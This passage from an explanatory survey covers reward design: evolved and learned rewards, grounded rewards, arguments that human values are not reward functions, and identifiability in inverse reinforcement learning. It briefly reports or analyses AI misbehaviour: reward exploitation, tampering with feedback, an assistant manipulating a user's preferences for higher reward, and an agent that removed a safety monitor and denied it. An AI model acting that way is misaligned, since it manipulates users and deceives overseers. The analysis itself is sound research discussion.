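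In another world, food was inside two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave a hungry agent −0.01 instead of −0.05 when it had just opened a box. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they already knew how to open them when the food arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn this after the food arrived, and mostly waited beside one box for it to close again.

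The difference was largest for an agent with a poor model of its world. Singh and colleagues placed it in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, and it did not remember which corridors it had just checked. Its reward was a weighted sum of a term for eating and a term for novelty. The novelty term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place.

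| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| 0.147 × eating + 0.989 × novelty | 408.7 |

When it was rewarded only for eating, the agent kept expecting worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The novelty reward made it search the corridors systematically. A bonus that speeds up learning but leaves the best policy unchanged would not have helped, because getting stuck was the best policy according to the agent's own model. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, that a creature that fully understood the world would do best by maximising its number of descendants, but one that does not is better off also valuing things like food and sex.

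These results support the claim that a limited agent can do better on an objective by learning from a different reward. They are weaker evidence that such rewards emerge by themselves. The researchers guessed that novelty would help with the worms and included it among the reward's components, so the search only had to find its weight. They also had to write F, and a search can exploit flaws in F much as an agent exploits flaws in a reward.

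Other researchers write rewards for exploration directly, without a search. One such reward is empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines it as the most information an agent's action can carry about the next state. When outcomes are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in one step. A square with four reachable neighbours has an empowerment of 2 bits. The agent can reach two states from either Home or Shop, so both have 1 bit, and empowerment gives it no reason to prefer the Shop. Belikov also warns that an agent may settle in a small area that offers many options and explore no further.

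### Selection without a stated objective

Nature has no fitness function that scores each life and ranks the results. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, therefore left it out. They simulated a flat world in which agents find food by touch and with distance sensors. At every step, the simulation does the following:

1. Each agent moves, gains energy from any food it eats, and loses energy by living and moving.
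2. It may have a child, with a probability that rises with its energy.
3. It may die, with a probability that rises with age and falls with energy.

A child gets 40 percent of its parent's energy and a randomly mutated copy of its parent's reward function:

reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_move × force of movement

The two weights, w_food and w_move, stay fixed for life. The child does not inherit its parent's policy, so it has to learn to find food from scratch. Agents whose rewards lead to good learning live longer and have more children, so those rewards spread.

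The first agents had weights close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, w_food was positive for nearly all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10, although nobody had programmed food to be rewarding. The weight for movement varied more between runs. It became slightly negative in three, which saves energy much as fatigue does, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborn agents, which have not yet found any food to learn from, although it makes experienced ones waste energy.

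The results also depended on how hard it was to survive. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, agents lived for about 121,000 steps on average instead of 6,300, and w_food hardly rose because agents could survive with almost any reward function. When the food moved from corner to corner, the weight for movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

Kanagawa and Doya then added a second kind of food. When it contained only a fifth of the usual energy, its evolved reward weight ranged from negative to positive. When it was poisonous and drained the agents' energy, its weight was still positive in most runs. The weight for normal food was much larger, and the agents still survived. Selection in these simulations reliably produced only the reward that mattered most, while the others drifted. The researchers also had to choose conditions in which a population could last. When they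 doubled the energy used by movement, all ten test populations died out.

Running learning inside evolution takes a lot of computation. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave agents a fixed reward tied to the survival and replication of their genes, including the copies that relatives carry. In two simple worlds, these agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. Abrantes and colleagues also note that a fixed reward avoids a problem with evolved rewards, which always lag behind because the behaviour that helps an agent survive and reproduce changes as the other agents evolve. But someone outside the world has to count the genes, so the reward works only in a simulation.

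### Rewards that change with the ecosystem

Kanagawa and Doya's agents pass on their reward functions with random changes. In Bailey's algorithm, Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation (RULE), the changes depend on the parent's experience. Bailey tested it in a simulated ecosystem of plants and mobile creatures called Ents, which eat, reproduce, trade and can pick up coins. Their reward is a weighted sum:

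R = θ_food × food eaten + θ_offspring × births + θ_pain × pain + further terms for coins and three other things Ents can exchange

Bailey chose the starting weights by hand, with 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring and 0.3 for each coin. The weight for pain stays fixed as an anchor. RULE changes the others as follows:

1. An Ent inherits its weights from its mother, together with an expectation of how much reward of each kind it will have collected by each age.
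2. During its life, the program adds up the rewards of each kind that it receives.
3. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program compares these totals with the expectations for her age.
4. For each kind of reward, if she has collected more than expected, her offspring gets a slightly higher weight and expectation. If she has collected less, both are slightly lower.

None of these steps tests whether a behaviour is useful. An Ent that collects many coins passes on a higher weight for coins. But if collecting them leaves her less time to eat and mate, she has fewer offspring than Ents that collect few, so the population's average weight for coins falls. Bailey compares this to a majority vote. All Ents share one policy, which keeps learning from the changing rewards.

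Coins were useless, and chasing them took time and energy. When Bailey kept the supply of coins constant at 50 or more every ten seconds, the population always died out. In the main experiment, the supply began at 10 and rose steadily, reaching 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. The table shows how many populations survived.

| What could change | Slower rise | Faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
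| Bodies, through genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, rewards and bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out. In the populations that survived with RULE and unchanging bodies, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to 0.04 or less, while the weights for food and offspring barely changed. Ents still picked up a coin if it was close, but no longer gave up a meal for it. Bailey notes that even under the original reward, Ents would have earned more by collecting fewer coins and avoiding an early death. They did not discover this policy before the population collapsed. RULE therefore seems to have helped in the same way as the novelty reward in the worm experiment, by changing the reward to suit a learner with limited time.

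In the last row of the table, where bodies could also evolve and the coins increased quickly, every population died out. Bailey's explanation is that random genetic variation did more harm than good under stress, and the populations shrank before the rewards could adjust.

In further tests, picking up a coin had a direct effect on the body. When coins acted as vitamins, which gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward weight for picking them up rose to the maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. Ents came to rely on the vitamins, and the weight for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less. When coins were a weak poison and increased slowly, their weight fell to about 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. None survived when the poison was stronger and the coins increased faster. RULE could also increase the weight of a reward that had never been used. Ents that had never seen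 a coin started with a weight of 0.001 for picking one up, which stayed near zero when coins were useless but eventually reached 1 when they were vitamins.

RULE can only adjust weights for things already on Bailey's list, and he leaves open the problem of how to add an item when something unforeseen appears. He also doubts that anyone could work out an Ent's goal from its evolved weights. A high weight for food might spread because Ents that eat a lot starve out a competing species and so gain space. An observer who correctly inferred the reward function would learn that the Ents value food, but not why valuing food had helped them spread.

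### Rewards from measured consequences

Rewards can evolve in simulation because thousands of creatures can be allowed to fail, but this isn't an option for an assistant that works for people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose another way for such an assistant's rewards to arise from its environment. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where a person rates an agent's answer or action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate.

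Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards instead, which an agent computes from measured consequences. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design program from the tensile strength of the materials it designs. People can provide grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted instead of prejudging the recipe on paper. Silver and Sutton's main example of what grounded rewards make possible is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs.

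A proof checker gives one clear signal for one task, but a general assistant has to serve whatever goal its user has. Silver, Sutton and others had argued earlier that maximising even a single simple reward in a complex world might produce broad intelligence, since it could require many skills. But Silver and Sutton concede that such an agent would not obviously do what its user wants. They propose letting the user's goals determine which signals count. A neural network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward. This reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or use exam results if they want to learn Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

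The proposal has two levels of optimisation:

- The agent looks for a policy that earns as much as possible of the reward r_φ, which the network computes from measured signals.
- The system adjusts φ, the network's parameters, so that the resulting behaviour satisfies the user as much as possible.

This has the same structure as the optimal reward framework, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness. Silver and Sutton say that one can see the feedback as the agent's overall objective and the measured signals as material for an internal reward that serves it. This is practical because people need to give only a little feedback, while the agent can learn from measurements all day. Suppose a fitness assistant learns from step counts alone and pushes its user into exhausting walks. The user complains, and the network gives less weight to steps and more to sleep. In an assistance game,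 the same complaint would be evidence about a fixed goal that the machine is trying to identify, whereas here it directly changes what the machine is optimising.

Silver and Sutton only sketch the proposal and report no experiments with it. They expect feedback to correct a bad reward step by step. For example, if an agent were maximising paperclip production, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Critics question whether this correction would come in time and whether the agent would refrain from tampering with the feedback. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents may become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking. They compare adjusting the reward to the way people set goals for one another and revise those goals when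 someone exploits them, and say that neither process guarantees perfect alignment.

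## The view that a reward function is the wrong thing to look for

Every approach so far assumes that the machine should maximise a number, whether that number comes from a designer, a demonstrator or a heart-rate monitor. Some critics reject this assumption because they think human values do not have the form of a reward function, so even a perfect method of inference could not recover them as one. Their case is partly mathematical, about which goals a reward can express, and partly philosophical, about what people's preferences are like.

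### Goals that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer who has a task in mind for a learning agent. She must convey it through a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. She may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Under each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

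One of their examples requires a different action in each of two states. Suppose a hill road and a river road both join Home and the Shop, and Alice wants a robot to walk her dog out by one road and back by the other, in either order. If the robot went out by the hill, it should return by the river, so the river road from the Shop must have the higher reward. If it went out by the river, the hill road must have the higher reward. Both roads lead Home, so only the immediate reward can separate them. That reward depends only on where the robot is and which road it picks, so it cannot favour both roads at once.

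Alice would have no trouble if she settled on one order. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a reward function can convey any single policy with fixed actions by giving 1 for every action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation uses much the same trick. The trick is little help to a designer, who has to know the right policy already to use it.

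No reward can express "always go in the same direction" on a grid if the state is only the agent's position, for the same reason as in the dog walk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the best ones under some reward exactly when the whole set can be described by listing the permitted actions for each state separately. No reward can therefore make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, since always playing rock would be just as good.

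Abel and colleagues also found a fast algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tested, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets rose as the policies in a set became less alike. But a random set of policies is not a task that anyone wants done, so we can infer little from these results about how often real designers would run into the problem.

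### When goals do reduce to a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a reward can express a goal. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (records of everything the agent observes and does) and lotteries over histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences exactly when they meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

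| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy, for someone who cannot rank them |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into two others does not change which is better | A limit on average energy use |
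| Continuity | Some lottery between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | A value that no amount of anything else can outweigh |
| Temporal indifference | Earlier events may reduce how much later ones matter, but never reverse which is better | Walking back by the other road |

When all five hold, the value of a history has the familiar form:

value of a history = reward for its first step + discount factor × value of the rest

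The discount factor may differ from step to step, which makes this slightly more general than the usual MDP.

An ordinary goal can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its operator wants the shortest average journey that uses no more than 10 units of energy on average. A slow plan takes 30 minutes and 10 units, and a fast one takes 20 minutes and 12 units, so the operator prefers the slow plan because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose each plan is mixed with a frugal one that takes 40 minutes and 6 units, with a coin toss deciding which of the two is used. The slow mixture averages 35 minutes and 8 units, and the fast mixture averages 30 minutes and 9 units. Both are within the limit, so the operator now prefers the fast mixture. Independence requires the preference to stay the same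 when both plans are mixed with the same third plan in this way.

Bowling and colleagues say their result neither proves nor refutes the reward hypothesis. They add that irrational behaviour is not a counterexample, since a person may pursue a goal badly even if the goal meets the conditions. Critics therefore have to show that the goals themselves violate the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, because of the first condition, accepting the hypothesis rules out goals whose parts a person cannot compare.

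### Preferences with gaps

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people have goals a reward function cannot represent. In their example, someone can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking them equally good. If she thought them equally good, a small grant for staying would decide the matter, but she may still be undecided when offered one. A reward function assigns a number to each option, so it must rate one higher or both the same, and neither matches her view. A machine that maximised this reward might steer her towards one country before she had formed any preference.

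In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain about a person's reward function but assumes that there is one to find. If the person has not yet formed a preference, there is none to find, and a machine that reads one into their next remark has made it up.

Decision theorists have long argued that a rational agent cannot have gaps in her preferences. Suppose she has a place in the democracy with the grant and swaps it for the secure country, since neither is better. She then swaps that for the democracy without the grant, since neither of those is better either, and has lost the grant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with the philosopher Elliott Thornley's rule of never accepting an option worse than one already turned down. She refuses the second swap because it would leave her with a worse option than the one she gave up in the first. The rule prevents the loss without filling the gap,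 which seems enough to show that gaps need not be irrational.

### Preferences that people construct

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, even the preferences people do have are derived from other judgements. People first judge options by concepts such as helpfulness, honesty or beauty, then weigh these judgements against one another, as far as they can, before deciding. The weighing depends on context, and the same person may weigh things differently as a parent and as an employee. A reward function inferred from her choices captures the result of the weighing but not her reasons, so it may be a poor guide to choices she has never faced.

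One could make helpfulness and honesty features in a weighted sum, as Abbeel and Ng did with lanes and collisions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such concepts are not simple observable properties. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. This objection applies more to simple features than to rewards, since a large neural network might learn to make such judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models may already approximate the meaning of many of these concepts.

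### Preferences that the machine changes

A machine can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the MDP to model this by giving the person a set of possible reward functions and letting the machine's actions affect which one she holds.

Suppose a woman at home wants to be in a shop, and each time step she spends there is worth 1 to her. A machine can take her there, or it can make a remark that instantly makes her want to stay home instead, where each step is then worth 1 to her. If the machine scores each step by what she wants at that step, then over ten steps the trip is worth 9 and the remark 10, so it makes the remark. If it scores every step by what she wanted at first, the remark is worth nothing, so it takes her to the shop. But this second machine will keep taking her to the shop even after she has changed her mind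 for good reasons of her own.

Armstrong and Mindermann worried that a machine could not distinguish a person's new wants from damage to her old ones. In the 2024 paper, the machine has perfect information about what she wants at every moment, but someone still has to decide which of those wants count. The paper compares eight natural ways to decide, each of which can either permit undesirable influence or make the machine too cautious to be practical. Existing training methods have the same problem. For example, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that methods that use human comparisons optimise for the preferences people had when the data was collected.

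Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a separate reward for each instruction does not help either. If an assistant adds up its rewards across instructions, it gains by persuading users to ask for easier things. They propose deliberately leaving the assistant's preferences incomplete. It would have complete preferences about how to carry out a given series of instructions, but none between one series and another, so it would have no reason to influence what people ask. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

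### Standards for a role and written principles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its role instead of a person's preferences. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job should meet the standard for that job. The people affected would negotiate these standards, since people who want different things can still agree on how an assistant should treat them. This approach is meant to avoid combining everyone's preferences into one objective. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that such an objective cannot satisfy all of those preferences at once.

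OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a current example of written principles. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec also ranks sources of authority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*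 (2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it later. According to the passage, the model can point this out but should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A machine that simply maximised an inferred reward would have no reason to distinguish between the two.

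Mowshowitz observes that the five values frequently conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, which teaches a model little about hard cases. The principles therefore leave the model to judge trade-offs that a reward function would state as numbers, and that judgement comes from training. If the training scores answers by how well they follow the principles, those scores are again a reward and can be wrong in the same ways. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Spec is also not yet a standard agreed among those affected, since OpenAI writes it and asks the public where they disagree.

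### Longer memories and smaller tasks

Defenders of rewards can solve the dog walk problem by letting the robot remember the last road it took. A reward of 1 for taking the other road then captures the task exactly. Remembering the first direction solves the grid problem in the same way, and if the state includes past promises, a reward can favour keeping them. More generally, Bowling and colleagues show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are enough for a suitable reward to exist if it may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then the change that step makes to the value of the history so far.

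Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because even with two possible actions at each step, there are over a million action sequences after 20 steps. The more a reward function can express, the less behaviour reveals about it, so this defence of the reward hypothesis also makes IRL harder. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples better, or she may value exactly that sequence and nothing else. Basing rewards on longer histories also doesn't help the woman who cannot rank freedom and security, and it cannot determine which of a person's changing wants a machine should serve.

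A more modest defence of reward functions is that they only have to be good enough for the task. Google's route planner does not need to know how its users weigh freedom against security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree. They accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a bounded task, and that much of the appeal of reward functions is their compactness, which any practical replacement would have to match. They object to using a learned reward as the target for an assistant that works across all of a person's life. Christiano also thought goal inference would fail in that setting, though he saw the obstacle as modelling people's mistakes.

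### Evidence that could decide between the sides

The mathematical dispute is now mostly about how often reward functions fail to express the tasks people want done. Researchers could test this by collecting such tasks, having people mark which behaviour is acceptable, and running Abel and colleagues' algorithm on the results. The impossibility results would matter little in practice if nearly every task became expressible once the agent remembered a few facts. If most tasks needed long histories, designers would have good reason to use something else, such as the logical task descriptions that some researchers already give to learning agents.

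Experiments can also look for gaps in preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two studies that found them in people, but a gap that closes after an hour's thought isn't much of an obstacle to a reward function. A useful test would give people time, information and the option not to choose, then slightly improve one of the alternatives. If they settled on stable rankings that didn't depend on the order of the questions, a reward function would be a fair summary of what they want. If they kept declining to choose, or the order of the questions determined their answers, the critics would be right that there was no complete ranking to infer.

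The most telling comparison would be between two assistants with the same underlying model and the same amount of human input, one maximising a reward inferred from its users and the other following standards its users had agreed on. Researchers would have to follow the users for months, in situations that neither the data nor the standards had covered. They would also need a control group without an assistant, to see whether either assistant had shifted what its users wanted towards things that were easier to provide. The users' own satisfaction could not show which assistant was better, because an assistant that had changed their wants might score very well on it.

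## How much of a reward function ideal behaviour reveals

Even if a person does have a reward function, which critics dispute, it is hard to infer from her policy because many reward functions lead to the same policy. This is true even in the best case, where the observer knows the environment, has unlimited data and uses exactly the right behavioural model. The policy itself is easier to learn. Cao and colleagues note that if the person sometimes takes every action, and can get from any state to any other, an observer can learn her policy and the dynamics by counting for long enough.

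### Potential shaping

Programmers often add extra rewards to steer a learning agent towards states where it can earn a lot, a practice known as shaping. The bonus for arriving in the Shop was an attempt at this, and a bonus of 3 made the agent walk back and forth forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which extra rewards are safe. The designer chooses a number Φ(*s*) for each state, called its potential, and adds this to the reward for every step from *s* to *s′*:

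γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The agent receives the potential of the state it enters, scaled down by the discount factor, and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, and the proof takes only a few lines. Along any path *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

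The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later potential. After *n* steps, only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) is left, and the first term shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The total therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so the order of the policies stays the same. The proof does not use the dynamics, so it holds in every environment.

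In the world of Home and Shop, let the potential be 0 at Home and 10 in the Shop. The original reward was 1 for staying in the Shop and 0 otherwise. The new reward is 9 for moving to the Shop, −10 for leaving it, and 0 for staying in either place.

| Policy | Original value of Home | New value of Home | Original value of Shop | New value of Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the Shop and stay there | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
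| Stay in whichever place it starts | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Go Home and stay there | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Move at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Every value of the Shop has dropped by 10, and every value of Home is unchanged. Going to the Shop and staying there is still the best policy.

The same calculation shows what was wrong with the arrival bonus. A potential of about 3.33 in the Shop also adds 3 for arriving, but it subtracts 3.33 for leaving and 0.33 for each step the agent stays. When the agent leaves one step after arriving, the 3.33 is discounted to 0.9 × 3.33 = 3 at the time of arrival, so a round trip gains nothing extra. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential. They also proved the converse, that any change that does not come from a potential, other than multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make a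 worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

This freedom is useful to a designer, but it means that an observer can't tell from ideal behaviour alone whether a person likes being in the Shop or likes going there but hates leaving, because the best policy is the same in both cases.

### What mistakes reveal

A demonstrator who never makes mistakes shows only which action is best in each state, while one who makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes also shows how much better it is than the alternatives. In the earlier Bayesian example, where the temperature (the number we divide the values by before taking the exponential) was 1, the demonstrator moved from Home 71 percent of the time and stayed in the Shop 87 percent of the time. These frequencies imply that at Home, moving was worth 0.9 more than staying, and in the Shop, staying was worth 1.9 more than leaving.

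Suppose a person also receives 0.5 for each step she stays at Home, or loses 0.5 for it. Her best policy is the same either way, so a perfect demonstrator would behave identically in both cases. But if she likes staying at Home, the gap at Home shrinks to 0.4 and she moves 60 percent of the time. If she dislikes it, the gap grows to 1.4 and she moves 80 percent of the time.

Noise does not help distinguish a reward from a version of it changed by potential shaping, however. Under the shaped reward, moving from Home is still worth 9 and staying there 8.1, while staying in the Shop is worth 0 and leaving it −1.9. The gaps are again 0.9 and 1.9, so the demonstrator behaves exactly as before. If the shaped reward had been a fourth candidate in the Bayesian example, every trip would have been as likely under it as under the true reward, so no number of trips would have changed the odds between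 the two.

### A reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues found all the rewards that fit a given noisy policy. They use the model that IRL shares with econometrics. Under this model, the original reward produced the earlier figures of 66.5 percent for moving from Home and 84.4 percent for staying in the Shop, slightly below the Boltzmann-rational ones. Let π be the observed policy and σ the temperature. Choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces π with *v* as its value function:

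R(*s*, *a*) = σ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (expected *v* of the next state)

The table applies this formula to the two percentages above, with σ = 1.

| Chosen values of Home and Shop | Stay at Home | Move to the Shop | Stay in the Shop | Leave the Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 and 11.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10.9 and 1.7 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 |
| 0 and 0 | −1.09 | −0.41 | −0.17 | −1.86 |

The top row is the original reward, and the middle row is the version shaped by a potential of 10 in the Shop. In the bottom row, the reward of each action is the logarithm of how often she takes it. All three reward functions predict the same behaviour. A person may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the rewards it leads to later, and her choices show only the sum of the two. Cao and colleagues see separating the two as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

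With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function consists of *nk* numbers. The policy provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves *n* of the reward function's numbers undetermined, one for each state. In the two-place world, two of the four are undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles, for tasks of fixed length. Behaviour still determines the reward up to potential shaping, except in situations that practically never occur.

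The bottom row is useful even though it gives every action a negative reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the logarithm of the observed policy, used as a reward, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Under this reward, a person who starts at Home earns about −1.9 by going to the Shop and staying there, and about −10.9 by never leaving Home. The difference is 9, the same as under the true reward. An observer therefore doesn't need to know what she likes about the Shop to work out how much she loses by never leaving Home.

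The number 9 is meaningful only relative to the temperature σ, though. Doubling both the rewards and σ leaves behaviour unchanged, so van der Laan and colleagues fix σ at 1 by convention. This is harmless for one person, but an observer who used the same convention to compare two people would conclude that the more erratic one cared less about everything.

### Rewards that depend on where an action leads

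A reward can also depend on the outcome of an action. For this more general case, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) found a further ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which they call S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. S′-redistribution raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others while keeping the average the same, so an observer cannot detect it.

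Suppose the only way from Home to the Shop is a bus that reaches the Shop nine times out of ten and otherwise returns its passengers Home. One passenger gets a reward of 1 for the ride, however it ends. Another gets 2 for arriving and −8 for being returned, which averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. A third gets nothing for arriving and 10 for being returned, which also averages 1. All three take the bus equally often, even though being returned Home is a penalty for the second passenger and the only source of reward for the third.

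Outcomes that never happen don't affect the average, so their rewards can be anything. In the original two-place world, choosing Stay in the Shop never leads Home, so a person could give that outcome a reward of a million and nothing she did in that world would reveal it.

This ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, as in the theorem of Cao and colleagues. That simplification is reasonable as long as the bus keeps its timetable and its rate of breakdowns, because replacing the rewards for the different outcomes with their average never changes a prediction about this environment.

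### How far behaviour ranks the alternatives

A noisy demonstrator's policy identifies the reward except for potential shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove this for Boltzmann-rational people and for the model that Cao and colleagues use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turn one into the other. Every reward that fits a noisy demonstrator's policy therefore ranks all policies in the same order.

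Perfect behaviour determines which policies are best, but except in a world with a single state and two actions, it does not always determine the order of the rest. For the person who gains or loses 0.5 for staying at Home, moving at every step is worth 0, while staying at Home forever is worth 5 if she gains and −5 if she loses, so the order of these two policies depends on which it is. A machine that always finds the best policy does not need this order. But learning programs often end up with a policy that is less than the best, so Skalse and colleagues think it may be prudent to preserve the whole order.

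Even identifying the best policies requires assuming that a perfect demonstrator takes each action tied for best at least some of the time. Otherwise, a reward of zero everywhere again fits any behaviour. Under this assumption, someone who always leaves Home cannot have a reward of zero everywhere, because she would then sometimes stay.

A perfect demonstrator may also never visit some states. If she starts in the Shop and never leaves, her behaviour shows almost nothing about what she would like at Home. An observer can conclude only that life at Home is not good enough to make leaving the Shop worthwhile. Noisy demonstrators do not have this problem, because they eventually visit every state they can reach.

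These results also affect how researchers should test an inferred reward against a true one. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading. The original and shaped rewards of the two-place world differ by up to 10, yet they rank all policies alike. Conversely, if someone multiplies a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001, the results are nearly equal as numbers but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's solution is a family of distances called STARC, for standardised reward comparison. One way to calculate such a distance is as follows:

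1. Choose any policy and compute the value V of each state when following it, separately for each reward function.
2. Replace each reward by the average, over next states, of R − V(*s*) + γV(*s′*), which removes potential shaping and redistribution.
3. Divide each result by its overall size, which removes differences of scale.
4. Measure the distance between the two results.

With the policy of staying wherever the agent starts, both rewards of the two-place world become 0 for staying in either place, 9 for leaving Home and −10 for leaving the Shop, so the distance between them is zero. In general, a small distance guarantees that choosing policies by one reward loses little under the other, while a large distance means that some choice of policy would lose a lot.

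### Choosing actions and explaining them

The remaining ambiguity does little harm if a machine only has to act well in the environment where it observed the demonstrator. All the candidate rewards have the same optimal policy, and if the demonstrator is noisy, that policy is also better than any other by the same amount under each of them. This makes Russell's 1998 observation that optimal behaviour does not determine a unique reward less discouraging. Because the observer here knows how the person turns rewards into actions, the situation is also much better than the one Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which a reward and its exact negative fitted equally well.

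Someone who wants to understand the person learns less from her choices. Under the original reward, she enjoys every moment in the Shop. Under the shaped one, she enjoys the trip there, feels nothing once she has arrived and dreads going home. A psychologist would regard these as different people. Her choices show what she should do next wherever she is, but not where it would be best for her to start. The Shop has a value of 10 and Home 9 under the original reward, while under the shaped one the Shop has a value of 0 and Home still has 9.

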